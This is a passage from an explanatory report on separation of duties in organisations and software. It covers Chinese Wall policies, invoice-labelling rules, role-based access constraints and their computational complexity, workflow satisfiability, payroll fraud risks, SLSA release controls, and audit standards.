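The model groups all the files about one company into a dataset, and groups the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. Suppose a firm has files on Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. A new analyst may open any of them. Once the analyst has opened a file on one oil company, the system refuses every file on the other, but Bank-A's files remain available because a bank does not compete with an oil company. Young's *The Chinese Wall Policy* gives a similar example of a lawyer who advises American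 Airlines and so should not advise United Airlines, but may advise McDonald's.

To enforce this, the system records which files each user has opened. It opens a new file only if every file the user has already opened is either about the same company or in a different conflict class. A list of current permissions would not be enough. If an analyst falls ill, for example, the manager has to know whether the colleague taking over the client has ever seen a competitor's files. Brewer and Nash used this case to show that the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard military model at the time, could not express the policy, because it compares a user's clearance with a file's classification and keeps no record of past access.

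The system must keep a single access history for each person. If it kept a separate history for each program a person ran, an analyst could open Oil Company-A's files in one program and Oil Company-B's in another. Even a single history is incomplete, because it omits what an analyst learned about Oil Company-B in a previous job.

Secrets can also leak through files that two analysts share. One analyst may read the files on Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and another may read those on Oil Company-B and Bank-A. If the first copies Oil Company-A's plans into Bank-A's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore allow a user to write to a company's files only if the user cannot read any other company's confidential data. This rule is severe because an analyst who has opened the files of both Oil Company-A and Bank-A can write to neither.

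A firm that enforces such a wall may need several analysts. With five competing motor companies as clients, it needs at least five, since each analyst may see only one of those companies' files. It may need more if analysts are free to choose which clients' files they open. For example, if all five also open Oil Company-A's files, none of them may open Oil Company-B's.

But these analysts do not check one another. Each may read a client's files and give the advice alone, and a firm whose clients do not compete could have one analyst for all of them. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992) describes the aim as preventing information flows that give an individual consultant a conflict of interest. The rule limits what a person may do next based on what that person has already seen. It resembles dynamic separation, under which a clerk who prepared a payment may not approve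 it. However, the clerk's restriction covers only that payment, which someone else must approve before the money moves. The analyst's restriction lasts as long as the record does, and the analyst's work for Oil Company-A needs no one else's approval.

An analyst who has never seen a competitor's files could bill Oil Company-A for work that nobody did without breaking a Chinese Wall policy. A firm could also separate duties and still break the policy, if one person prepared each bill and another approved it but the approver could read the files of both oil companies.

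## How software enforces the rule

A computer system can separate duties statically or dynamically. Under static separation, an actor never holds the permissions for two conflicting steps. Under dynamic separation, an actor may hold both permissions but may not use both on the same item.

*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) compares these approaches in a purchasing department that processes each invoice in three steps. One employee enters the invoice into the computer, another verifies that the goods have arrived and the price is as agreed, and a third authorises payment. Static separation assigns one step each to the department's data entry clerks, purchasing officers and supervisors.

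Nash and Poland, who worked for a British security company, thought that real offices don't usually run like this. When invoices pile up, an officer with nothing else to do enters some of them, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But officers never verify invoices they entered themselves, and supervisors never authorise payment on invoices they verified themselves. Nash and Poland proposed a rule to match this practice, under which employees may perform a step on an invoice if they have permission for that kind of step and have performed no other step on that invoice.

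| Step | Static separation | Nash and Poland's rule (nobody acts twice on one invoice) |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | Clerks | Clerks, officers, supervisors |
| Verify | Officers | Officers, supervisors |
| Authorise payment | Supervisors | Supervisors |

Their rule keeps some static separation, since clerks still cannot authorise payments. (They also describe a payment device that needs approval from two fixed teams of officers.)

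### A label on every invoice

To enforce the rule, the system gives every invoice a label with one space for each kind of step. At first, each space holds one of two markers, "not yet executed" or "not permitted". When an employee asks to perform a step, the system checks that:

1. the step is on the employee's list of permitted steps;
2. the label allows that step on this invoice;
3. the employee's name does not appear on the label beside any other step.

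If all three are true, the employee performs the step and the system writes the employee's name in the space.

Suppose Frank, a purchasing officer, enters invoice 501 to help clear a backlog. The system records that Frank entered the invoice and then does not let him verify it. Grace, another officer, can verify it, and Frank can verify invoice 502, which a clerk entered.

The system can also use the label to enforce the order of the steps, by refusing to authorise payment until there is a name beside "verify". If someone changes the price after Grace has verified the invoice, the system can replace her name with "not yet executed", so that somebody must verify it again. Nash and Poland found that the method was simple to build and took few resources to run. They warned that its designers must understand how the steps relate to one another, or an unusual but valid label could permit a step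 that leaves the invoice in an invalid state.

A label on the invoice covers only the invoice. The order and the delivery record for the same purchase are separate items. If each has its own label, the employee who placed the order can also authorise payment, because the invoice's label does not include that employee's name. The company can prevent this by using one label for the whole purchase.

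A lunch break can also delay a payment. If Helen is the only supervisor in the building and has already verified an invoice, nobody can authorise payment on it until another supervisor comes back. Nash and Poland expected employees to get around such delays by borrowing passwords, so they proposed letting a second person redo the earlier step. Grace verifies the invoice again without changing any data, her name replaces Helen's on the label, and Helen can then authorise the payment. They compare this to crossing out a signature on a paper form so that someone else can sign and take over the responsibility.

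This works only if Grace checks the invoice. If she only clicks through the screens as a favour, Helen has in effect both verified the invoice and authorised the payment, although the label shows two names. Keeping the replaced name in the log would be a sensible precaution, because an auditor could then look for supervisors who often ask colleagues to redo their steps.

### Users, programs and data

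Clark and Wilson's rule E2 can also express case-by-case separation. It requires the system to keep a list of permissions, each naming a user, a program and the data the program may use on that user's behalf, and to run only what the list allows. One permission might let Frank run the verification program on invoices 501 to 600. When Frank enters invoice 501, the system would have to remove that invoice from the permission so that he could not verify it.

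Nash and Poland accepted this as a possible method but thought labels would often be simpler. If 20 supervisors may each perform any of three steps on any of 10,000 new invoices, the system must store 600,000 permitted combinations of person, step and invoice, and update them after every step. Labels need only three spaces per invoice, or 30,000 in total.

E2 names individual users, and Nash and Poland argued that many readers had missed why. If an entry allows any officer to verify any invoice, the system cannot treat Frank and Grace differently on invoice 501. Readers could miss this because Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper said that each user must have access only to certain programs, which suggests static separation. Under static separation, a job title works as well as a name, so the auditors at the 1987 workshop could propose replacing "user" with "job function".

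Some researchers had claimed that the mechanisms of the Orange Book, the US military standard, could enforce Clark and Wilson's rules with small extensions. One proposal marked each program with the roles that could run it. Nash and Poland showed that this scheme cannot stop officers who may both enter and verify invoices from doing both on the same invoice. To prevent this, the company would have to forbid all officers from entering invoices, which is static separation.

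In *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, Simon and Zurko (1997) criticized Clark and Wilson's model for requiring an administrator to maintain the separation by hand when granting users the right to run programs. The work was difficult, so administrators rarely repeated it, and the lists of who could do what became fixed.

### More kinds of separation

Simon and Zurko thought static separation too rigid for real organisations, and collected several kinds of dynamic separation. In the simplest, people may hold two conflicting roles but not use both at the same time. Nash and Poland's rule, which Simon and Zurko call object-based separation, lets people use both roles at once but never on the same item. This rule can be too strict, because an officer who entered an invoice could not perform even a harmless second step on it. Under operational separation, people may hold several roles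 as long as those roles do not together cover every step of a task. This can also be too strict, since nobody could enter one invoice, verify another and authorise payment on a third.

Simon and Zurko proposed a combination called history-based separation. One person may have permission for every step of a task, but may not perform all the steps on the same item or collection of related items. The system must therefore record who performed each action on each item. Because the rule covers collections, an order, a delivery record and an invoice can count as parts of one purchase.

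History-based separation is also weaker than Nash and Poland's rule. Frank could enter an invoice and authorise payment on it, as long as someone else verified it. A company that wants different people to order and pay has to add that requirement.

*On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition* (Gligor, Gavrila and Ferraiolo, 1998) formally defines a wide variety of these rules and shows how they relate to one another. It concludes that administrators would need new tools to put the rules into practice, even in systems that already supported roles.

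Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, objected that "Separation of duty is not a complicated concept!" An administrator can specify it just by listing sets of events that must not all happen. One set might be Frank raising a certain cheque and Frank issuing it. If Frank has raised the cheque, the system blocks him from issuing it. Crampton also saw no need for the rules to specify the order of the steps, because a financial program is unlikely to let anyone issue a cheque that nobody has raised.

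The names can mislead because sources use them differently. Crampton calls the cheque rule "historical" and uses "dynamic" for limits on which roles and permissions people use while the system is running. In a widely used American standard, "dynamic separation of duty" means only that a person may not use two conflicting roles in the same session, which is much weaker than Nash and Poland's rule.

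### Roles and what they are for

Much of the later research assumes role-based access control, in which administrators assign permissions to roles and roles to people. This reduces administrators' work, because a new clerk needs one role instead of a long list of individual permissions. Li and colleagues report that all major database systems had come to support role-based access control, and they cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles.

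A company that uses roles usually separates duties by limiting which roles one person may hold. Li and colleagues distinguish this limit from its aim, which, as described earlier, is that no k − 1 people together hold all the permissions for a task. The limit is usually a rule that nobody may hold t or more roles from a given set, so it restricts each person's roles rather than a group's combined permissions.

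Suppose a company wants every purchase to involve at least three people, and creates three roles:

| Role | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Clerk | order, invoice |
| Receiver | receive |
| Approver | pay |

Its role rule forbids anyone from holding more than one of these three roles. A purchase needs permissions from all three, so at least three people must take part.

A year later, the company adds a manager role with permission to order, enter invoices and pay, so that managers can handle urgent purchases. Nobody updates the role rule. If Frank is a receiver and also becomes a manager, the system finds no violation, because Frank holds only one of the three roles in the rule. But Frank can now order chairs that don't exist, record their delivery, enter an invoice and pay it.

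Adding the manager role to the rule would stop Frank from holding both roles. But a manager and a receiver could still complete a purchase together, and the company wants to require three people. Li and colleagues proved that no role rule of this kind can require k people if some k − 1 roles together contain all the permissions and none of these roles inherits from another. Each of those roles can go to a different person, and no such rule forbids a person from holding just one role. The company has to take permissions away from the manager role or accept that two people can complete a purchase.

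The problem arose because someone gave the permissions directly to the new manager role. Many systems let a senior role inherit the permissions of junior roles, and count its holders as members of those roles. If the company had made the manager role senior to clerk and approver, each manager would have counted as both, and the original rule would have prevented anyone from becoming a manager.

### Checking the rule and checking the aim

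The system can easily check that everyone obeys a role rule by counting how many of the listed roles each person holds. When an administrator gives Frank a new role, the system only has to recount his.

Checking the aim directly is harder because it requires looking at groups. If a task must involve at least two people, the system checks whether any one person has all the permissions, which takes 40,000 checks at the bank. If the task must involve at least three, the simplest method checks every pair, or about 800 million pairs. For a minimum of four, it checks every group of three, or over 10 trillion groups.

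Li and colleagues proved that it is coNP-complete to check whether a system is safe, meaning that no group of fewer than k users holds all the permissions for a sensitive task. Anyone can quickly verify that a system is unsafe once shown such a group. But every known method of confirming that a system is safe can take exponentially longer as the system grows. A method that was always fast would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. The check is still manageable when k is small.

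A company could instead check once that its role rule achieves the aim, and then check only the role rule from day to day. But the first check has to cover every assignment of roles to people that the rule allows, including ones nobody has made yet. Li and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete too, even if the rule only forbids one person from holding certain pairs of roles and the aim is only that nobody can do the whole task alone. They found this surprising, because researchers had relied on role rules for years without questioning whether they worked.

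In practice, the check may still be fast, because a program can turn it into a logic problem. For example, it can check whether one person could complete a purchase at the company with the manager role. Let C, R, A and M mean that this person is a clerk, receiver, approver or manager, respectively. Ordering and entering invoices each require C or M, recording deliveries requires R, and paying requires A or M. The original role rule forbids having any two of C, R and A.

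The person must have R, the receiver role, so the rule excludes C and A. Ordering then requires M, the manager role, which also covers paying. The puzzle therefore has a solution, a manager who is also a receiver, which shows how the rule fails. Before the manager role existed, the puzzle had no solution and the rule worked, because the person would have needed C, R and A together, which the rule forbids. Computer scientists have spent decades improving programs that can solve most such puzzles quickly.

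A company also has to check the role rule less often, only when a role gains one of the relevant permissions or inheritance between roles changes, whereas it has to check the aim directly every time someone gets a new role. Li and colleagues thought it more promising to start from the aim and have a program generate role rules that are sure to achieve it. The crudest way is to forbid everyone from holding any two roles. This works whenever any role rule can, but at the bank it would forbid about 844,000 pairs of roles, so Li and colleagues developed a method that generates less restrictive rules.

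None of these checks would catch Bob, who in the earlier example placed an order and then swapped his permission to order for permission to pay. A single label for the whole purchase would catch him, because it would still show his name beside the order.

### Why session limits do not separate duties

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted a standard for role-based access control in 2004. It includes only two kinds of limit on roles, both called separation of duty. The static kind is the role rule described above. The dynamic kind lets a person hold two conflicting roles but not use both in the same session, which is the period between logging in and logging out.

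Li and colleagues argue that dynamic limits, which apply within a session, do not enforce separation of duty. A session has only one user, so a task that needs several people always takes several sessions. One person can log in as a clerk, order the chairs and enter the invoice, then log out, log back in as an approver and pay, without breaking the limit in either session. The researchers conclude that the limits serve least privilege, because they reduce what a person can do at any one moment. The standard also describes them as extended support for least privilege.

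Their argument seems right, because the system needs a record of what a person did in earlier sessions to catch a clerk who returns as an approver. Nash and Poland's label keeps that record, but a limit on the current session does not.

### Workflows that nobody can finish

A strict rule can also stop honest work. If three different people must each perform one step of a task and only two are on duty, they cannot finish it. Nash and Poland's lunch-break solution doesn't help, because redoing a step only changes whose name is recorded for it.

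Other cases are harder to spot. Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, describe a purchase with six steps and eight employees, whom they number:

| Step | Employees with permission |
|---|---|
| Create the order | 1, 2 |
| Approve the order | 2, 3 |
| Sign for the goods | 1, 3 |
| Create the payment | 3, 4 |
| Countersign for the goods | 3, 4, 5, 8 |
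| Approve the payment | 5, 6, 7 |

Whoever creates the order may not approve it or create the payment. Different people must sign and countersign for the goods, and different people must create and approve the payment. Finally, whoever creates the order must also sign for the goods. A requirement that the same person perform two steps is called binding of duty. (In the chair fraud, this would let the dishonest clerk sign for chairs that never came, so the protection would depend on the countersigner looking at the goods.)

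These rules allow the company to complete a purchase. For example, employee 1 can create the order and sign for the goods, employee 2 can approve the order, employee 4 can create the payment, employee 3 can countersign, and employee 5 can approve the payment. But only employee 1 has permission both to create orders and to sign for goods. If employee 2 creates an order, nobody can sign for the goods. If employee 1 is ill, the company cannot complete any new purchase, even though at least one of the seven remaining employees has permission for each step.

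The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether any assignment of people to steps obeys all the rules. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, proved that it is NP-complete, even if the only rules list who may perform each step and require different people for certain pairs of steps. A proposed assignment is easy to check, but every known method of finding one, or showing that none exists, can take exponential time. Wang and Li also found an error in a fast method that Crampton had published earlier for a similar model, and Crampton confirmed the error.

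Wang and Li's proof uses a general form of map colouring, in which connected points must have different colours, chosen from a limited set. Each point represents a step, each colour an employee, and each connection a requirement that different people do the two steps. A method that quickly assigned employees to steps could therefore also quickly solve the colouring problem, which is famously hard.

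A company usually has far more employees than steps, whereas colouring problems usually have far more points than colours. This makes the company's problem much easier if the only rules, apart from who may perform each step, are that certain steps need different people. Suppose a task has six steps. If at least six people may perform a certain step, the company can leave it until last, because the other five steps can use at most five of those people. It needs to search only among the steps that fewer than six people may perform. There are at most six of these, with at most five candidates each, which gives at most 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. With 500 employees, trying every possible assignment would mean about 16 million billion combinations.

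Wang and Li proved that the problem also remains manageable for short tasks if certain steps must share the same person. Their method for different-person rules takes time that grows roughly as kᵏ for k steps. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, reduced this to roughly 2ᵏ. For 20 steps, that is a drop from about 10²⁶ to about a million, although the newer method also takes longer as the number of employees grows. Crampton and his colleagues also proved that nobody can improve on their method much unless a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles is false.

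The shortcut fails if the rules involve relationships between people. In Wang and Li's example of a university grant proposal, the reviewers must not have a conflict of interest with the person who prepared it. Having enough people is no longer sufficient, because someone left over at the end may be that person's spouse. Wang and Li proved that with arbitrary relationships of this kind, there is very probably no method whose running time depends mainly on the number of steps.

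Karapetyan and Gutin's experiments suggest that this matters less in practice. They generated artificial tasks near the boundary between possible and impossible, where the problem is hardest, and ran general-purpose solving programs on them. With ten employees per step, the best program solved at least half of the 50-step tasks in under a minute each. These tasks had no relationship rules, but solving time grew with the number of steps in much the same way when the researchers added some.

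### Checking before and during the work

If the system assigns all the steps at the start, it needs to check only once that employees can finish the task. Crampton and colleagues explain that if employees choose steps as they go, the system must check before accepting each choice that employees can still finish the task. It treats every completed step as one that only the person who did it may perform, and solves the problem again. In the six-step purchase, this check would stop employee 2 from creating an order, even though employee 2 has permission to do so.

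A software company may sell a workflow without knowing who will use it. Crampton and colleagues suggest testing it with as many imaginary people as there are steps, each allowed to perform any step. This shows whether any group of people could complete the workflow, and a few more tests can determine the smallest number needed.

For the six-step purchase, that number is two. One person can create the order, sign for the goods and approve the payment, and the other can approve the order, countersign and create the payment. The rules about pairs of steps allow the same person to order goods and approve the payment for them. In Karapetyan and Gutin's example, only the lists of permissions prevent this, by letting nobody both create orders and approve payments. A small firm using this workflow would lose that protection if it gave everyone every permission, even though it would break none of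 the workflow's rules.

Wang and Li studied whether a company can finish a task when up to t people are absent. The absences may all occur before work starts, people may leave during the task and not return, or different people may be missing at each step. Wang and Li describe the last two cases as a game in which one player removes people and the other assigns the remaining people to steps. They proved that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe this is harder than deciding whether the task can be finished when no one is absent.

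Suppose a task has k steps, and the only rules besides permissions are that certain steps must be done by different people. Giving k + t people permission for each step then guarantees that the task can be finished with any t people absent. At least k people with permission remain for each step, and the other steps can have used at most k − 1 of them. For a three-step task that must survive two absences, five people per step are enough. Fewer may be enough, and giving a permission to more people raises the risk of fraud.

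## Deciding which steps to separate in a real process

Software can enforce separations, but the company has to choose them. Separating every step would be slow and expensive, so accountants start from four functions that recur in almost every process: authorising transactions, holding the assets (custody), keeping the records, and reconciling, which means comparing the records with something outside them, such as a bank statement or a stock count.

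Lists of the functions differ a little. The auditor de Koning (1995), in *Security Within Financial Information Systems*, omits reconciling and adds executing the transaction. De Koning also argues that once the computer makes the entries, it matters more to separate successive phases, such as ordering goods, recording their receipt and authorising payment. This holds only if nobody can carry out a transaction without the computer.

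### Six conflicts in a payroll

Suppose a company divides its monthly payroll among four people. The personnel manager authorises payments by approving who is on the payroll and at what rate. The payroll clerk records them by calculating the month's pay and entering it in the books. The cashier holds the money and releases the wages from the bank account. The accountant reconciles the records by comparing the bank statement with the books, and the names of those paid with staff lists kept by the department heads.

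Four functions form six pairs, and each pair gives one person an opportunity that neither function gives alone:

| Functions one person holds | What that person could do |
|---|---|
| Authorise and release | Add an invented employee after the clerk has finished, and pay the wages |
| Record and release | Take $3,000 and enter it in the books as a tax payment |
| Release and reconcile | Take $3,000 and report that the bank statement matches the books |
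| Authorise and record | Give a friend a pay rise and enter it as overtime |
| Authorise and reconcile | Add an invented employee, then confirm that everyone paid works there |
| Record and reconcile | Enter too many hours for a friend, then pass the figure as correct |

In the first three rows, the thief can send the money. In the others, the thief needs the cashier to pay, which an honest cashier will do because the paperwork is in order.

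Even with all four functions separated, the personnel manager can add an invented employee to the approved list. The clerk will calculate the wages and the cashier will pay them, since both rely on that list. The accountant should notice that no department head has heard of this employee, but only after the company has lost $3,000. To prevent the loss, the company could have the department heads confirm the names before payday. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, tells federal managers to consider preventive controls first, because these generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources.

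De Koning describes another way to check the payroll of a firm that sells its employees' time. The wages paid should equal the hours available multiplied by the pay rates. The hours available should equal the hours charged to clients plus the hours spent on other work, and the hours charged should match the invoices. An invented employee of a consulting firm adds about 160 hours a month that no client paid for. Someone has to explain these hours, but an invented employee may still escape notice in a large department with a lot of unbilled work.

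Sometimes one person has to do part of a task that conflicts with their other duties. De Koning's example is a storekeeper who enters deliveries into the stock file that managers use to check the storekeeper. A well-formed transaction reduces the risk if its program also compares each delivery with the order and produces a list for someone else to check.

### How an auditor reads the table

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Its standard on internal control over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, recommends a walkthrough as often the best way to understand a process. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff and questioning them at each important point.

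At the payroll company, an auditor might follow one employee's October wages and note who performed each step. The auditor then lists everyone who *could* have performed each step and looks for people listed under more than one. If the payroll clerk, Lena, covered for the cashier in July and still has permission to release wages, she falls in the "record and release" row, although she has released none since.

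The payroll program might not show this, because Lena could have the permission on the bank's website instead. The US government's security catalogue, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, warns that such violations can span several systems. An auditor therefore has to identify who holds each account in each system before comparing people's permissions.

The missing separation can be a serious weakness even though Lena has stolen nothing. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and on how large that misstatement could be. An auditor must also consider compensating controls, which are later or indirect checks that make up for the missing separation. The accountant's monthly reconciliation could be one, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement,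 roughly one large enough to matter to investors.

Suppose the accountant only checks that total wages are within 5% of the $150,000 monthly budget, so differences of up to $7,500 pass. If the true wages match the budget, Lena could pay two invented employees a total of $6,000 a month and take $72,000 in a year without exceeding the limit. Comparing names would catch even one invented employee. Whether $72,000 is material depends on the company's size, but for the company's own purposes the cheaper check is a poor substitute for removing Lena's permission.

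### Releasing a software change

A programmer who can secretly change the payroll program may be more dangerous than a dishonest cashier, because the program calculates everyone's pay. Companies therefore also divide the release of software. Suppose Nadia writes a change on a branch, a separate line of development of the company's source code. Omar reviews the change and approves adding it to the main branch. A build service converts the main branch into a program that computers can run. Priya deploys the program, installing it on the production computers that run the real payroll.

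One of these permissions can be enough to put unreviewed code into use, because anybody can write code on a laptop without permission. If Priya is allowed to install any file in production, she can install a program of her own without Omar seeing it. Similarly, someone who controls the build service could insert code during the build.

| What one person can do | How unreviewed code gets into use | What closes the route |
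|---|---|---|
| Write a change and approve it | Approves it personally, or through a second account | Require a different person, and track who controls each account |
| Edit a change after approval | Shows Omar harmless code, then replaces it | Cancel the approval whenever the change is edited |
| Write code and start a build | Builds from a branch that nobody reviews | Refuse programs not built from the main branch |
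| Install any file | Installs a program made on a laptop | Accept only programs with the build service's signed record |
| Change the review rules | Turns review off, adds the code, turns it on again | Require a second administrator, and log the change |
| Administer the build service | Alters the program during the build | Require a second administrator, and log access |

An approver who can also deploy, but cannot write to the source code or install arbitrary files, is much less dangerous. Omar could then release only changes that someone else wrote, so he could release a bad one only if Nadia had written it. A small team that has to combine two of the jobs could therefore start with approval and deployment.

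In Clark and Wilson's model, rule E4 separates creating a procedure from running it. Someone must certify that each program leaves valid data valid, and decide which data it may work on. E4 forbids anyone who can certify a program from running it. De Koning recommends keeping development and production apart, even on separate computers, and controlling who may transfer tested programs between them.

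The rule does not prevent a programmer from exploiting an innocent user. If Nadia writes a payroll program that pays her salary twice and also certifies it, she doesn't need to run it herself, because the payroll clerk will run it on payday. So the company also needs someone independent of Nadia, such as Omar, to certify her work.

### What SLSA asks for

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is the Open Source Security Foundation's framework for protecting software as it passes from its developers to its users. Its first draft covered source code and builds, but version 1.0 covered only builds. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, restored the rules for source code (SLSA, 2025).

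SLSA's *Source* requirements have four levels. At level 1, a team keeps its code in a version control system. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite and a record of how each version was made. At level 3, the system enforces the organisation's own rules, such as passing certain tests. Only level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, either the author and a reviewer or, if the author is not a trusted person, two reviewers. They must approve the final version, and approval on one branch does not carry over to another.

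SLSA's Build requirements have three levels above zero. Level 1 requires provenance, a record of how the program was built, which is useful against mistakes but easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service must produce and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps that developers write.

The two tracks protect against different people. With build level 3 but no review, the build service would still build Nadia's unreviewed code. With source level 4 but no check at deployment, Priya could still install a program from her laptop. To stop both, the deployment software must check the signed record before installing a program, and reject any program from the wrong repository or branch. Priya must not be able to turn that check off.

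Reviewers also need to see every change they approve. SLSA describes an attack in which Nadia submits two successive changes together, the first adding malicious code and the second removing it. Omar sees only the combined difference, which is empty, and approves it. The malicious version is now in the main branch's history, where other systems may accept it as official. The remedy is to combine the changes into one new version or review each separately.

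SLSA is less consistent about automated accounts. Its list of threats recommends two-person review even for changes that robots make, because an attacker who takes over a robot could otherwise submit anything, but its source requirements let an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot, such as one that updates the outside software a program uses. They remove part of the danger by requiring that no one person can influence such a robot's identity or code. But a robot that copies in another company's code can bring in something harmful even when it works as intended.

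Administrators are probably the weakest point. SLSA recommends second approvals and logs for them, and leaves more detailed rules on running build and source platforms to a possible future track. De Koning found the same weakness in 1995, when most systems had poor facilities for dividing critical functions and relied too much on the system manager or security officer. A company could limit this person's powers or regularly review their actions in the logs, but de Koning thought neither was easy.

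### What current rules require

Official rules are often less specific than the payroll table. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue for federal systems that many other organisations use. Under its control AC-5, each organisation must decide and document which duties need separation, then define access permissions that support that separation. The Art of Service's *AC-5 Separation of Duties* reproduces the control's text. A minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 changed other controls but not AC-5.

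According to the discussion in AC-5, different people should perform different support functions, and whoever administers access should not also administer the audit logs. An administrator with both jobs could grant a friend a permission and then delete the evidence. STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties* lists the control for moderate- and high-impact systems, so it is not in the standard set of controls for low-impact systems.

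The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* gives examples of functions to assign to different people, including development, testing, administration, physical security, IT security and provisioning (setting up accounts and equipment). This would separate Nadia's duties from Priya's, but the document does not cover who reviews Nadia's code.

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is similarly general. Its control 5.3 requires organisations to separate conflicting duties and areas of responsibility but does not list which ones conflict. OSA's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* maps AC-5 to controls 5.3 and 5.18 (access rights) in the companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002.

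The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that handle card data. According to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4*, version 4.0.1 requires different roles for production and pre-production work, so that a company deploys only reviewed and approved changes. It also requires access controls between the two environments, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3*. With few staff, one person may hold several roles if other procedures keep that person accountable. SECURITM gives the standard's example of a developer who is also an administrator and uses an administrator's account in the development environment. One person still performs both roles, but with separate accounts the log records which role that person was using.

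The American auditing standard does not require companies to separate duties at all. It requires the auditor to judge whether the company's controls, taken together, would prevent or detect material misstatements. A small accounting department may limit the opportunities for separation, and the auditor then has to evaluate whatever the company does instead. (Amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 concern other paragraphs.)

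GAO's Green Book falls between these approaches. The 2025 edition, which replaced the 2014 edition starting in fiscal year 2026, tells federal managers to separate authority, custody and accounting, and a longer list adds reviewing transactions. For software, GAO wants each change to be authorised, documented, tested and independently reviewed, and suggests that different people design, test and implement new systems. Managers who find separation impractical must design another control for the same risk. GAO also warns that separation cannot entirely stop managers from overriding controls, because employees may collude.

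### When a company cannot separate the steps

A firm with an owner and one bookkeeper cannot divide four functions among four people, but it can take one function away from the bookkeeper. If the owner gets the bank statement directly from the bank and compares each payment with an invoice, the bookkeeper no longer does the reconciliation that could reveal their own theft. The owner will probably notice a payment to an unknown supplier, but perhaps not an inflated invoice from a familiar one.

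A later check limits a loss but does not prevent it, so its timing matters. GAO tells managers who cannot use a preventive control to strengthen and speed up their checks for problems. Suppose the bookkeeper could take $500 a day until the owner next looks at the statement. The loss could reach $10,000 if the owner checks every 20 working days, but only $2,500 if the owner checks every five, which takes about three more checks a month.

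The owner is then the main risk. At small listed companies, senior managers often take part in daily business, so they can override the controls they operate. *PCAOB to Auditors* (2009) reports guidance from the regulator's staff suggesting that auditors of such companies pay more attention to the chief financial officer. AS 2201 suggests closer oversight by the audit committee, a group of directors. A family firm without one may have only its outside accountant to check the owner.

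A company may also need to relax separation temporarily. Suppose the payroll program fails at 2 a.m. on payday and only Priya is available to repair it. Many companies prepare emergency access for such cases. Priya enters a reason, and the system gives her extra permissions for an hour, records her actions in a log that she cannot edit, and alerts her manager. In the morning, Omar compares the log with her reason and reviews the code she changed. If he rejects the change, the company reverses it.

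Emergency access suits steps whose harm the company can undo. Omar can reverse a line of code, but he may not be able to recover wages that Priya sent abroad. The emergency account should therefore let her repair the payroll program but not release payments. The company should also track how often people use the account. If Priya uses it twice a week, it has become a normal way to release software without prior review.

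Turning off the review rule for everyone is a worse solution, because other people's changes can get through unreviewed too. SLSA also treats this as a break in the control, so if someone adds code to the main branch while review is off, the organisation must restart its claim of continuous review from a later version.

Compulsory leave can expose frauds that need constant attention. Suppose a clerk who receives customers' payments steals $1,000 that customer A sent. When customer B pays $1,000, the clerk credits it to A so that A does not complain. The clerk then needs a payment from customer C to cover B, and so on. Accountants call this lapping. If the clerk is away for two weeks and someone else does the job, nobody uses new payments to hide the missing money, and a customer will soon ask why the company is demanding money already paid.

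The leave must be long enough for this to happen, and the clerk must not be able to log in from home. A colleague must also do the clerk's work, because no one will find anything if the payments sit unopened. Even then, leave would probably not expose someone who stole once and hid the theft with a single false entry.

Job rotation, in which employees exchange jobs every year or two, has a similar effect, and the newcomer may question old habits. But a move can let someone authorise payment for an order they placed in their old job, as Bob could in the earlier example.

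### Comparing companies

One way to test whether separation works is to compare the number of frauds or misstated accounts at companies with strong and weak separation. In the United States, researchers can sort companies using public reports of material weaknesses, which are serious failures of internal control over financial reporting. But these reports cover many faults besides poor separation, so researchers have to read the descriptions to find the relevant ones.

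The reports also depend partly on the outcome that the researcher wants to explain. AS 2201 treats both fraud by senior managers and the correction of materially misstated accounts as indicators of a material weakness, so a company can enter the weak group *because* someone discovered a fraud.

When auditors report material weaknesses because they found fraud, companies with weak separation can appear to have much more fraud even if separation has no effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have weak separation, and fraud occurs at 5% of companies in both groups, which is 5 weak companies and 45 strong ones. Auditors discover 20 of the frauds at strong companies and report material weaknesses there. A researcher who relies on the reports would count 25 frauds among 120 "weak" companies, or about 21%, and 25 among the other 880, or about 3%.

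Counting only frauds that began after the report removes this problem, but others remain. Small companies have fewer people to divide duties among, and they may also have less money and less experienced accountants, either of which could lead to misstatements. Comparing companies of similar size helps, but a badly run company may still have both poor separation and dishonest managers. Weak separation also makes fraud easier to hide, which biases the comparison the other way. A company with strong separation may report more small frauds because it catches them.

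A difference between the two groups is thus weak evidence that separation itself prevents fraud. A new rule that required some companies to separate duties and exempted similar ones would allow a better test, because the companies would not have chosen their own group. Researchers could compare how misstatements changed in each group after the rule took effect. Counting fraud would still be difficult, because the rule would also change how much of it was detected.

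## Collusion between the separated parties

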